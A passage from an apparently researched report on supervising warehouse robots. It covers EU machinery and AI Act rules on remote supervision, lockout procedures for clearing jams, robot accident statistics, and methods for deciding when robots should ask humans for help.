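If the same arm is mounted on a self-driving base, it becomes autonomous mobile machinery, and marking the cardboard is not on the list. The word "only" can be read in two ways. It may mean that nobody can give such an order remotely while the machine is in autonomous mode, but that would also stop a clerk at a desk from changing a robot's delivery, which people routinely do through fleet managers. Or it may limit only the supervisory function, so that other software can carry other orders remotely if it meets the general safety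 requirements. The second reading fits the wording better and avoids the odd result that a supervisor could restart the whole robot but not tell it where to grip. Its serious weakness is that a manufacturer could put a risky order in a different menu, and the short list would no longer restrict much.

In the second case, someone steers a mobile robot with a joystick. The regulation defines a driver as an operator responsible for the machine's movement, including one who guides it by remote control. The person at the joystick is therefore a driver, not a supervisor, and the rules for drivers apply. The driver must be able to see well enough to operate safely, using devices where direct vision is poor. Controls that could cause dangerous movements generally have to return to neutral when the driver lets go.

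A supervisor watching a stuck robot might want to drive it for half a minute, but changing modes is not on the list. Moving the machine to a safe position is, which could mean pressing a "go and park" button or steering the robot there by hand. If steering is allowed, it is unclear whether the supervisor counts as a driver while doing it, with a driver's safeguards. Either way, the wedged robot from earlier stays stuck if the supervisor has to work through the supervisory function, because the robot still has to obey its own scanner.

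The third case is a humanoid robot. A remote worker wearing a headset moves its arms to untangle a strap, while the robot's own software keeps it upright and places its feet. The worker seems to be driving the arms but only supervising the legs, whereas the regulation's categories assume that either the worker or the software is in charge. The requirement to stop immediately when the signal is lost is also awkward to apply. For a two-legged robot, it should probably mean a controlled stop with the balance control still running.

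Official guidance may settle some of this. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2026), which is drafting the European Commission's guide to the regulation, planned to cover overhead power lines before autonomous mobile machinery. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in its article *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that by November the Commission had published four chapters, including one on power lines, but the notes on autonomous machines were still unfinished. The complete guide was due by the end of the year. It will not be legally binding, so a court could still read section 3.2.4 differently.

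### The law in late 2026

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that machines placed on the European market before the regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 directive. Many warehouses will therefore run robots without a supervisory function for years. A company that later converts its forklifts to drive themselves may be making a "substantial modification" under the regulation, and would then take on a manufacturer's duties.

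A second law, the EU's AI Act, was meant to govern human oversight of some of these machines. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the text of Article 14, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. These requirements are much broader than the machinery regulation's short list, and they cover understanding as well as commands.

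Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the machinery regulation to a different section of an annex to the AI Act. Nearly all of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to products in that section. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation through secondary legislation called delegated acts, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, as well as the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

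The amendment has not yet changed the wording on the supervisory function, and Annex III stays as it is until the Commission acts. The latest official EU consolidation of the machinery regulation found for this report dates from 29 May 2026, before the amendment. A private consolidation from August, Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026), shows changes from the new law only in Articles 8, 20 and 47, which matches the amending text.

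Much of the software that supervisors correct would have fallen outside Article 14 anyway. Under the 2026 law, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the preamble excludes systems intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance. A camera system that detects people would count, but software that chooses a grip or plans a route usually would not, unless its failure would endanger someone.

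Industry argues that without the change, manufacturers would have faced two assessments of the same equipment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organization that follows workplace safety in Europe, gives the example of an anti-collision device. Its maker might have had to assess the device under the AI Act, then assess the whole machine, including the device, under machinery law. One set of rules written for machines would be simpler and might also fit better. The AI Act's right to "override" an output is unsuitable for a person detector if it means driving on despite detecting someone. But industry somewhat overstates the duplication, because the AI Act already allowed a single set of technical documentation for such products and let manufacturers include its risk checks in their existing procedures.

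Trade unions object that the change leaves a gap in protection. The timing leaves no gap if the Commission keeps to its schedule, because the same law also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for products to 2 August 2028. If the delegated acts are late, neither set of rules will cover machinery, though the machinery regulation's existing requirements for self-learning systems will still apply.

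The gap in content is harder to dismiss, because the delegated acts don't have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for organizations that use a system. According to Osborne Clarke's text, these organizations must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The machinery regulation mainly binds manufacturers and sellers, not the warehouse that employs the supervisor. Older European law on workplace safety fills part of the gap by requiring employers to train workers and consult them about new technology, but it doesn't clearly require that the supervisor have the authority to stop the line.

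The AI Act still applies directly to some other software in the same building. A system that assigns tasks to workers based on their individual behavior is high-risk for a different reason, and the duties that apply to it begin on 2 December 2027.

### The United States

American law has no counterpart to the supervisory function. OSHA has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and isolating them from energy, and on the "general duty" of employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm.

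The details come from voluntary standards. R15.06 is the American adoption of ISO 10218, R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, and B56.5 covers driverless industrial trucks. None of these is a statute that limits remote orders to a fixed list, so an American company could let a remote worker choose grips, steer robots and guide humanoids if its risk assessment supported doing so. This avoids the European question of what "only" means, but it leaves more to each company's judgment, and an employer may not learn that a regulator disagrees until someone has been hurt.

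### Blame without power

A law that names a responsible person but limits that person to a few orders could leave them blamed for failures they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

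One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel indicated that a relief valve had been sent a signal to close. Operators thought the light meant the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The operators received much of the blame.

A similar case could arise in a warehouse where one supervisor is responsible for 60 robots. One robot's scanner fails to detect a worker, and an alert appears on the supervisor's screen two seconds before the collision. The supervisor is looking at another robot and does nothing. The supervisor had no realistic chance of preventing the collision, since in the earlier stopping example 1.8 seconds passed before the robot began to brake. But the log shows an alert and no response, which looks like negligence.

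The reply is that clear duties on manufacturers prevent this. Under the European Union's regulation, the autonomous machine has to perform its safety functions by itself, so the manufacturer was responsible for preventing that collision. Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and a supervisor's inattention is easy to foresee. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The regulation imposes no duties on the supervisor. National laws under the EU's new product liability directive, due by 9 December 2026, will also make it easier to claim compensation from the makers of defective software.

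This reply is strong on who should pay for an injury. It is weaker on what happens to the supervisor, since the machinery regulation doesn't stop an employer from dismissing someone over a log entry. It is also weaker where no safety function is involved. If a supervisor fails to notice that a robot has been delivering the wrong parts all morning, no upstream duty in machinery law applies, and the supervisor is the easiest person to blame.

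Supervisors can still be at fault under Elish's argument. Someone who ignores a clear alert for a full minute, despite having a good picture and a working stop button, has made a mistake of their own. A fair judgment would depend on whether the person could have noticed the problem, understood it and given a suitable order in time.

The supervisor may not have the evidence needed to answer those questions. For machines with self-learning behavior, the regulation requires data on the decisions of software-based safety systems to be available for a year, but "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies. It gives the supervisor no right to see the data. To judge its supervisors fairly, a site would have to record what was on the screen as well as when the alert appeared. Otherwise the log would look the same whether a supervisor failed to respond because the camera picture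 had frozen or because they weren't paying attention.

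## Going in to clear a fault

A remote supervisor cannot pick up a burst box or pull a strap out of a wheel. Somebody has to enter the space where the machine moves, and that person depends on the machine staying still until the work is done. This is the most dangerous form of intervention. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths, at least 24 of them during maintenance, which includes clearing jams.

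### Why a stopped machine can still move

A warehouse worker in Washington State tried to remove a piece of debris from a laser-guided forklift. The forklift started again and crushed the worker, according to Layne's summary of the state's investigation. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, apparently describing the same accident, mentions a piece of plastic that had interfered with the robot. Reaching into a vehicle that is waiting for an obstruction to clear is especially dangerous, because removing the obstruction may let the vehicle drive on. Automatic restart makes a large fleet practical, but it endangers anyone who assumes that a waiting robot is switched off.

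A second official investigation, in Michigan, concerned a 29-year-old man who died in January 2001. He had recently changed the mold on a 1,500-ton injection molding machine, according to ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*. Layne adds that the man was on top of the machine's robot, looking for the tools he had used, when the machine automatically began its next cycle. The robot struck him on the head.

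Neither machine was isolated. A stop is a state of the control system that lasts until a person or the software gives a new command. Even when a stop cuts the power, the control system can usually switch it back on. Isolation physically separates the machine from its energy sources, so that no command can move it.

A machine often has sources of energy besides electricity. Compressed air can close a gripper, and a raised arm can fall under its own weight. A jam can also store energy, so if a carton is holding back a belt under tension, the belt may jump forward when a worker cuts the carton free. The European Union regulation therefore requires a way to isolate a machine from every energy source and to release any remaining energy without risk to anyone.

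Lockout keeps the energy off. The worker padlocks the isolating switch and keeps the key. Under the regulation, an isolator must be lockable if reconnecting the energy could endanger someone, or if the worker cannot check from every accessible point that the energy is still off. On a long conveyor line, the switch may be 30 meters away and out of sight. The lock prevents a colleague who finds the line stopped from turning it back on. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) lists operation of the robot by somebody else among the immediate causes of accidents in Korea.

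### From request to restart

Suppose a carton has jammed where a conveyor feeds a robot arm inside a fence, and mobile robots bring racks to the other side. A safe entry might go as follows:

1. The worker asks to enter and names the cell. The supervisor checks that it is the same cell as the one on the screen and records who is going in. After a robot killed a worker at an American car plant in 1979, it kept working for 30 minutes before anyone found the body, according to Layne.
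2. The fleet manager sends nearby mobile robots elsewhere and closes the area to new ones. This is only traffic control, so the area also needs a barrier or a safety-rated stop.
3. The worker switches off the electricity and compressed air to the arm and the conveyor, locks each isolator and keeps the keys. If several people enter, each adds a lock.
4. The worker releases stored energy, for example by venting the air and propping up the arm, then tries the start button to confirm that nothing moves.
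5. The worker removes the carton and takes every tool out of the cell.
6. Everyone leaves. The worker checks that the cell is empty, including the places that are hard to see from the gate, and closes it. Each person removes only their own lock.
7. The worker restores the energy, and somebody with a view of the cell starts the machine. The fleet manager reopens the area last.

Counting the tools in step 5 may look fussy, but the man in Michigan had gone back for his.

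Some employers consider step 3 unnecessary when the fence has an interlocked gate, which stops the arm when the gate opens. ISHN reports that one employer argued that the arm could not move while the gate was open, and that restarting it meant closing the gate and pressing several buttons. The employer said anyone inside would therefore hear the gate close, see a colleague at the control panel, and have time to react.

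This argument has some merit for a small cell with one entrance. But without a padlock, the worker's safety depends on noticing a warning, understanding it and getting out, perhaps while lying under a conveyor in a noisy building. The gate also doesn't protect the worker from a raised arm or trapped air unless the designer has dealt with those separately.

In 1984 a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the robot killed him. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), the federal account of the case, concluded that the barrier around the cell was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against accidental entry. Nobody on site seemed to have recognized that the back of the robot could crush a person against a fixed pole. The worker would have needed to understand the robot's whole range of movement, including the parts unrelated to its task.

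### When the machine has to move during the work

Technicians cannot clear some faults with the power off. They may need to back the arm away from a crushed carton, or watch a joint move to find out why it sticks.

An enabling device makes this safer. It is usually a hand-held switch with three positions, and the machine can move only while the technician holds it in the middle position. Letting go stops the machine, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person might do either. The switch only permits movement, which the technician commands with a separate control.

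Reduced speed gives the technician time to use the switch. Industrial robots in this mode are commonly limited to 0.25 meters per second. If the technician takes half a second to react, the arm moves 12.5 centimeters before it begins to brake. At 2 meters per second, it would move 1 meter. A slow arm can still crush someone against a pole, so the technician also needs room to step back.

The European Union regulation sets four conditions for running a machine with a guard open or a protective device disabled:

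- The machine has to block all other operating modes.
- Hazardous movements may happen only while someone keeps acting on a control.
- They may happen only in reduced-risk conditions, with no danger from linked sequences.
- Nobody may be able to set off a hazardous movement by acting on the machine's sensors, on purpose or by accident.

If a machine cannot meet all four together, the manufacturer has to provide other measures that make the working area safe.

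An accident in Nebraska shows why the condition about sensors matters. Somebody unintentionally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck and killed a worker, according to Layne. In automatic operation, a blocked sensor may mean that a part has arrived, but a hand or a sleeve can produce the same signal.

These conditions also suggest a way to free the mobile robot whose scanner kept it wedged against a rack. A technician beside it could select a maintenance mode and drive it out slowly with an enabling device. The technician could see both sides of the robot and stop it by releasing the device.

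### Walking onto a floor of mobile robots

A warehouse can't lock out several hundred robots every time a person goes in to pick up a dropped parcel. It has to stop the robots in part of the floor, move them out of that area, or let them keep working around the person.

Amazon says that employees who enter the robot area wear a vest that robots can detect from a distance, so the robots can slow down and plan a way around them. Previously, it says, employees had to mark out the part of the floor where they would be working. This describes how the system is supposed to work, not how often robots come too close or how many people get hurt.

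Petković and colleagues tested a related idea with their simulated fleet manager, which moves robots out of a straying worker's way. It first pauses all the robots, then plans a path that the worker follows on a hand-held screen or through augmented-reality glasses. It reserves each stretch of the path from the earliest moment a fast walker could reach it until the latest moment a slow walker would leave. Robots slow down in an outer zone around the worker and stop if they enter an inner one. If the worker strays and the software cannot find a safe new plan, it tells the worker to stand still.

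The headline reduction of 91 percent is for one worker, with close encounters falling from 5.40 a minute without prediction to 0.49 with it. But a much simpler predictor, which assumed that people keep walking in roughly the same direction, did slightly better, at 0.39. With three workers, all three methods produced 0.13 encounters a minute, so prediction made no difference.

The gain in output was clearer. In runs with three workers, people completed an average of 9.2 tasks with the full system and 3.0 without prediction, and total deliveries rose by 29 percent. Each figure is an average of ten 12.5-minute runs. If gains were similar in real warehouses, letting people in properly would reduce production less, and supervisors would have less reason to discourage it. But the simulation assumed that safety systems worked, which is a major assumption when a loaded robot can weigh close to 1,000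 kilograms.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch. The wheel moved and ran over his hand. No one should have to reach into a robot's path to use its safety controls.

### What the accident records show

Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description. Suresh and colleagues did the same with insurance claims. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) is based on the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Lee and colleagues used Korean government statistics and investigation reports.

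| Source | Place and period | Cases | Type of robot | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 stationary, 7 mobile | Probably an undercount; some descriptions are very short |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | 54 accidents with stationary robots, 23 with mobile ones | Employers' narratives lack structure and detail |
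| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 injury claims | 937 fixed, 64 mobile, 75 unclear | Leaves out most very large employers, which insure themselves |
| Lee and colleagues | Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | Industrial robots | Broad task categories |

These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a robot accident. Researchers at NIOSH, the American occupational safety institute, had earlier reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance. That is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* attributes part of the difficulty of counting to the lack of standard injury codes for robots. Keyword searches also return false matches. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include a worker who died of natural causes as well as one crushed by a robot arm in February 2024.

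Much of the harm occurs outside normal production. Layne counted 24 deaths during maintenance, 59 percent of the total, and the true share could be higher because some descriptions may have left the maintenance out. Seventeen of the 24 descriptions specify the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance appears in 42 percent of the cases up to 2004 and 73 percent of the later ones, but the later descriptions were more detailed, so the work may not have become more dangerous.

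In Korea, 43 percent of the accidents happened during maintenance and another 11 percent during installation or preparation. Lee and colleagues classed the remaining 46 percent as "operation", but link them to abnormal jobs such as removing foreign material without stopping the robot properly. The share that happened during non-routine work is therefore probably well above 54 percent, though the published categories do not show how far above.

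The industry largely agrees. Patrick Davison, then director of standards development at a robotics trade association, said in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* that serious injuries during production were "very unlikely". That is too strong, because 17 of the 41 deaths Layne counted have no recorded link to maintenance. Even if several of those descriptions are incomplete, some of the deaths probably happened in ordinary production.

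None of these studies can show how dangerous an hour of fault-clearing is, because none measured how many hours people spend on it. If maintenance and fault-clearing account for 59 percent of the deaths but take up 5 percent of the time people spend near robots, an hour of that work is about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If they take up 30 percent of the time, it is about three times as deadly. Both figures for working time are invented, and the records give no reason to prefer either.

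The same gap makes it hard to tell whether robots are getting safer. Claims in Ohio fell by about half over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. But they could not calculate a rate per employee, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the firms. The deaths in Layne's study stayed roughly level, at seven to nine in each five- or six-year period, while robot use grew. That suggests fewer deaths per robot, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a technician inside a fence.

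### Making the safe way quick

Lee and colleagues classify 237 of the 369 Korean accidents as directly caused by unsafe behavior, including going into dangerous places. They want risk assessments to pay more attention to workers' personal and psychological traits. Training matters, since a worker who does not know that a jammed belt is under tension cannot protect against it. But "unsafe behavior" can also be a reasonable response to a procedure that takes too long.

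Suppose a cell jams 12 times a shift. The full entry procedure takes six minutes, and reaching in takes 30 seconds. Following the procedure every time takes 72 minutes a shift, while reaching in takes six. A worker with a production target saves more than an hour by taking the risk, and on most days no one is hurt. Workers in many factories disable safeguards, and they usually say they do it because the safeguard slows the job down or gets in the way.

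If a better design cuts safe entry to 90 seconds, the procedure takes 18 minutes a shift, and the time workers could save by skipping it falls from 66 minutes to 12. If the designer also halves the number of jams, that saving falls to 6 minutes.

The European Union regulation requires designers to limit the need for people to intervene and to make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe. If a blockage is likely despite precautions, the manufacturer must explain in the instructions how to clear it safely and, where appropriate, provide the protective devices and tools to do so. Automated machines must also have a connection for diagnostic equipment, which could let a technician find some faults without going in.

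For the jammed carton, the best solution might be a long hook and an opening too small for anyone to reach the robot arm through. If people still have to enter, one lockable isolator beside the gate could shut off the arm, the conveyor and the compressed air together, while leaving the neighboring cell running. The arm could move to a resting position before the power goes off, so that nobody has to prop it up. The control system could record where each item was, because people are less likely to isolate the machine if they then have to spend ten minutes resetting it. On a floor of mobile robots, a robot with a minor fault could drive itself to the edge, where a technician can work on it away from the traffic.

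These accident studies did not test whether quicker procedures prevent injuries, so the case for them is based on the kinds of accident recorded and the time workers save by taking risks. Quick access can also create a danger if people start repairing motors under a procedure meant for clearing jammed cartons. The designer can limit this risk by having the quick procedure open only the part of the cell where cartons jam, and requiring full isolation to reach anything else.

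## When a robot should ask for help

People can fix many faults without entering the cell. If a suction arm fails to lift a parcel because its software has misidentified the boundary between two boxes, a person looking at the camera picture can often fix this with one click. But that person may be in another city, attending to other robots, so the software has to send them a question, and its designers have to decide when it should do so.

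When a machine requests help, it asks a person to make a decision and then acts on the answer. An alarm only draws attention to a condition, such as an overheating motor, and leaves the person to work out what to do. A failure report records something that has already gone wrong, such as a mobile robot finding that the object it came to collect is missing. An override starts with the person rather than the machine. One event can produce several of these. For example, a robot arm that drops a parcel might log the failure, sound an alarm because the parcel is blocking a belt, and ask which parcel to pick next.

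When a robot asks for help, the software does part of the work that the five conditions for a useful override would otherwise require of a person. It detects the problem and usually offers suitable commands. The person still has to understand the picture and answer correctly in time. But if the software misses a problem, it sends no request, and perhaps nobody looks.

### One exception at a picking arm

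Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, in *Robots Work, People Rule*, describe how requests work at their employer, Plus One Robotics, whose remote assistants are the "crew chiefs" mentioned earlier. Suppose one of the company's arms is moving parcels from a heap to a sorting belt. With a retry added, an exception might go as follows:

1. Detection: the arm lifts, but no parcel comes with it. The system registers a failed pick.
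2. Retry: the software tries another grip. Each attempt takes time and could damage the parcel, so a designer might allow only one or two.
3. Request: the system sends the camera image to a waiting crew chief.
4. Answer: the crew chief looks at the same image the robot used and clicks on the best item to pick.
5. Execution: the arm picks that item, working out the movement itself.
6. Logging: the system stores the request, the answer and the data that led to them.
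7. Training: engineers use the stored answers to update the vision model.

The paper sets no deadline for the answer, but a request should have one. For example, if nobody answers within 15 seconds, the arm could leave the parcel and pick another. Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation*, a company article, lists what the robot does while waiting as one of the main design choices. The robot might halt, hover over its target, or abandon the task and restart. Hovering saves a second or two if the answer comes quickly, but an arm that is already holding a parcel by suction should probably put it down before waiting.

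The performance figures all come from the vendor. Suay and colleagues report that the system deals with an exception and returns to autonomous work within 5 to 6 seconds. They tested it for 15 weeks at a production site, where about 23,000 of 36,000 pick cycles, or 64 percent, led to a request for help. The vision model was trained on about 9,000 images of items that looked different from those at the site. Its average precision, which measures how well it finds objects (1 is perfect), was 0.95 on the original test images but 0.58 on images from the site. Retraining with the crew chiefs' answers raised the score on the site's images to 0.82 and barely lowered it on the original ones.

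Plus One Robotics reports a much lower rate from a larger sample. Crew chiefs intervened in 3.8 million of 250 million picks by 60 robots, or 1.5 percent. The company says they respond in 2 to 5 seconds and can correct more than 98 percent of problems remotely. Its cost figures are harder to accept. According to the article, 300,000 interventions cost about $15 million when done by local staff ($50 each) and $750,000 when done remotely ($2.50 each). At those rates, 3.8 million remote interventions would save about $180 million, but the claimed saving is nearly $5 million. The figures are consistent only if most of the remote interventions did not replace a visit by local staff.

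The first person to see a robot's request for help sometimes has to pass it on. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes how Cognicept, a company in Singapore, handled calls from mobile robots. Junior operators took most of them, for example by matching a lost robot's sensor readings to its map. They passed harder cases to line managers, who each had five operators and could call a contact at the site. If a robot had tipped over, staff checked all its sensor data and alerted someone nearby before unlocking it remotely. European law may soon limit what remote operators can order a mobile robot to do.

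### What asking costs

A robot should ask for help when the loss it expects from going ahead is greater than the cost of asking:

chance of failure × cost of failure > cost of help

Suppose a worker who earns $18 an hour takes 20 seconds to answer a robot arm's request for help. The answer costs $0.10. If a failed pick costs $5 in damaged goods and cleaning, a 2 percent chance of failure has the same expected cost, so the arm should ask only when the chance of failure is above 2 percent.

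This threshold is so low that most requests will turn out to be unnecessary. If the arm asks about 100 picks that each have a 3 percent chance of failing, 97 would have succeeded without help. The 100 answers still cost $10 and prevent $15 of damage.

Wages are only part of the cost, because the arm stands idle while it waits. If those 20 seconds also cost $0.20 in lost output, the threshold rises to 6 percent. At the vendor's figure of $2.50 for a remote intervention, asking for help with a possible $5 failure would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were above 50 percent.

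The rule so far assumes that the helper is always right. If the helper sometimes gives a wrong answer that also leads to a failure, asking replaces the robot's chance of failure with the helper's. The robot should then ask when:

chance of failure > (cost of help ÷ cost of failure) + helper's error rate

The table shows the resulting thresholds when help costs $0.10.

| Cost of a failure | Helper is never wrong | Helper is wrong 1% of the time | Helper is wrong 5% of the time |
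|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| $5 | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| $50 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.2% |

A robot should ask for help when its chance of failing exceeds a certain threshold. That threshold can never be lower than the helper's own error rate, because a robot that fails less often than its helper gains nothing by asking. The helper's mistakes barely affect the threshold when failures are minor, but they determine almost all of it when failures are serious.

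The formula also assumes that the helper errs equally often on every parcel, which is unlikely. A crumpled gray bag on a heap of gray bags is hard for both the robot and the helper. If the helper fails at half of the picks the robot would fail at and none of the others, asking prevents only half of the expected damage. The threshold for a $5 failure then rises from 2 to 4 percent.

A robot may also have alternatives to asking for help, such as diverting a parcel to a manual station. If a worker there can handle the parcel for $0.08, diverting it is cheaper than asking about it. A robot arm's safety functions, not these cost calculations, should determine whether the arm moves toward a person.

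### From a score to a decision

To apply the rule, a designer needs the robot's chance of failure, but a vision model or planner produces only a score. The simplest method is to treat that score as the probability of success and ask for help whenever it falls below 98 percent. This works if the score is well calibrated, meaning that picks scored at 98 percent succeed about 98 percent of the time. Many models are overconfident, so an engineer can instead compare the scores of several thousand past picks with their outcomes and set the threshold at the score where 2 percent of picks failed.

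Conformal prediction is a more formal way to decide when a robot should ask for help. It uses past cases to set a threshold that limits how often the method is wrong, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots whose plans came from a large language model.

Suppose a robot arm has to choose among several grips for a parcel, and engineers want its shortlist to include the right one at least 90 percent of the time. They collect 99 past cases in which they know the right grip. For each case, they subtract the model's confidence in the right grip from 1, so a high number means low confidence in the right grip. They sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. If that number is 0.7, the shortlist for any new parcel includes every grip with a confidence of at least 0.3.

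If only one grip is on the shortlist, the arm uses it. If the model scores grip A at 0.62 and grip B at 0.31, both are on the shortlist, and the arm asks a person to choose. Ren and colleagues also include a "none of these" option like the one recommended earlier.

The 90 percent is an average over many parcels and doesn't guarantee the result for any single one. It holds only if new cases come from the same mix of situations as the past ones. For the robot to complete 90 percent of its tasks, the person must also answer correctly, and the arm must be able to carry out the chosen action.

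The last condition mattered in the researchers' own tests. With a target of 85 percent, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had the right plan in 87 percent of trials but completed the task in only 76 percent. In another test, an arm sorting toy food to a simulated person's tastes succeeded in 74 percent of trials, close to its target of 75 percent. It would have succeeded in 38 percent without help, but it asked at least one question in 92 percent of trials. Conformal prediction can make a weak planner meet its target by having it ask more often. When the researchers tried a different language model on the kitchen tasks, without the robot, the method called for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

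A robot that asked for help with nine parcels in ten would be of little use in a warehouse. The target success rate is also set separately from the cost rule, so someone still has to work out whether the extra successes are worth the extra questions.

### Sharing a few helpers among many robots

If five robots ask for help at once and one person is free, four have to wait. Helping one robot then delays the others as well as taking up paid staff time, so the threshold for asking should rise. The software also has to decide which robot to help first.

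Supervisors can use the cost rule to decide which robot to help first. A robot with a 30 percent chance of a $1 failure has an expected loss of $0.30, while one with a 4 percent chance of a $20 failure has an expected loss of $0.80. If both questions take equally long to answer, the supervisor should help the second robot first, although it is much less likely to fail.

Two older research projects tried to automate this choice. In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Swamy, Reddy and colleagues had people supervise four simulated robots and recorded which one they chose to steer. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scores each robot, assuming that a person is more likely to pick a robot the higher its score is compared with the others. When the person later supervises 12 robots, the software switches their control to the highest-scoring robot.

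Comparing the robots with each other made the model more accurate. A simpler model treated every robot the person had passed over as one that needed no help, even though another robot may just have needed help more. In tests with a simulated user, the simpler model matched that user's true preferences 32 percent of the time, and the comparative model 79 percent.

Twelve people then tried the system on a navigation task in a video game. Their robots did significantly better when the software chose which one they steered. In a pilot study, the software had only highlighted a suggested robot and let people choose, but they found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. The hardware test was very small, with one of the researchers driving up to three little robots around a course. The method also copies the person's judgment, so if someone tends to help the wrong robot out of four, the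 software will do the same with 12.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies several helpers and robots that learn from the help they receive. The software gives every robot a priority and sends each free helper to the highest-priority robot that nobody is helping. A robot with zero priority gets no help even if someone is free. Helpers stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they don't keep switching between robots.

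In the researchers' preferred version, helpers attend first to robots that are stuck, then to robots whose software is uncertain, then to robots at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, though, stuck robots wait while helpers teach the others, because a badly trained robot would soon get stuck again.

Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 helpers. For each unit of help, the fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much with their method as with the alternatives. But the helpers were algorithms, and the researchers assumed that these helpers understood each robot's situation perfectly and switched between robots without delay. With four real robot arms and two people, the method beat the alternatives by only a small margin.

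The researchers' explanation applies to any system that asks for help when it is uncertain. The robot arms had to push a cube toward a goal, and often several pushes were equally good. People chose among them arbitrarily, so the software that learned from their choices was uncertain which push to make, even though any of them would have worked. A parcel with three good places for a suction cup could cause the same unnecessary request for help.

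### Detecting a failure as it happens

Newer robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, without a separate planner whose options a person could inspect. *SAFE* (2025) reports that they succeed 80 to 90 percent of the time on tasks they have trained on and 30 to 60 percent of the time on new ones. Since 2025, researchers have been building detectors that monitor these models as they run and signal when a task seems to be failing.

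A model's confidence is of little use for deciding when a robot should ask for help. *SAFE* compares methods by how often they give a failed attempt a higher warning score than a successful one, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. On new tasks in simulation, four measures based on the model's confidence in its output averaged 54 to 62. The paper's detector, a small neural network that uses the model's internal activity, averaged 77 to 78. It adds less than a millisecond to each step, but engineers have to train it on examples of failure.

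*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't need failed examples. It measures how far the model's internal activity is from anything in its training data, and whether successive plans agree. These models usually plan a short series of movements, carry out part of it and plan again, so if the new plan keeps contradicting the rest of the old one, the robot is probably in trouble. The detector raises a flag if either signal passes its threshold.

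The researchers tested the detector on six real tasks with two models. It scored 1.00 for one model on a kitchen task and 0.63 for the other on a task with cups, where 1 means that it catches every failure without false alarms. Buyers would therefore have to test such a detector on their own robots and goods.

A flag is also much less useful if it comes after the damage. In two of the real-robot examples in *SAFE*, the flag came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a detector on the moments before each failure and counted a detection only if it came no later than the failure. They averaged the results over settings that falsely flag between 0 and 40 percent of successful attempts. With a real robot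 on unfamiliar tasks, the detector caught 26 percent of failures in time, compared with roughly 20 percent for flags raised at random. On familiar tasks it caught 48 percent. These figures depend on another AI model, which determined from the videos when each failure began.

The same study tested what happens to conformal thresholds when the tasks change. A standard method sets the threshold to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. It succeeded in 57 to 71 percent of test runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21 percent on unfamiliar ones. The method of Podolinsky and colleagues limits missed failures as well as false alarms, and it kept false alarms below the chosen rate in 40 to 86 percent of runs on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison somewhat favors this method because it excludes the 4 to 7 of 14 runs in which the method set no threshold. That outcome is still useful, because an engineer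 then learns before installation that the detector cannot deliver the required error rates.

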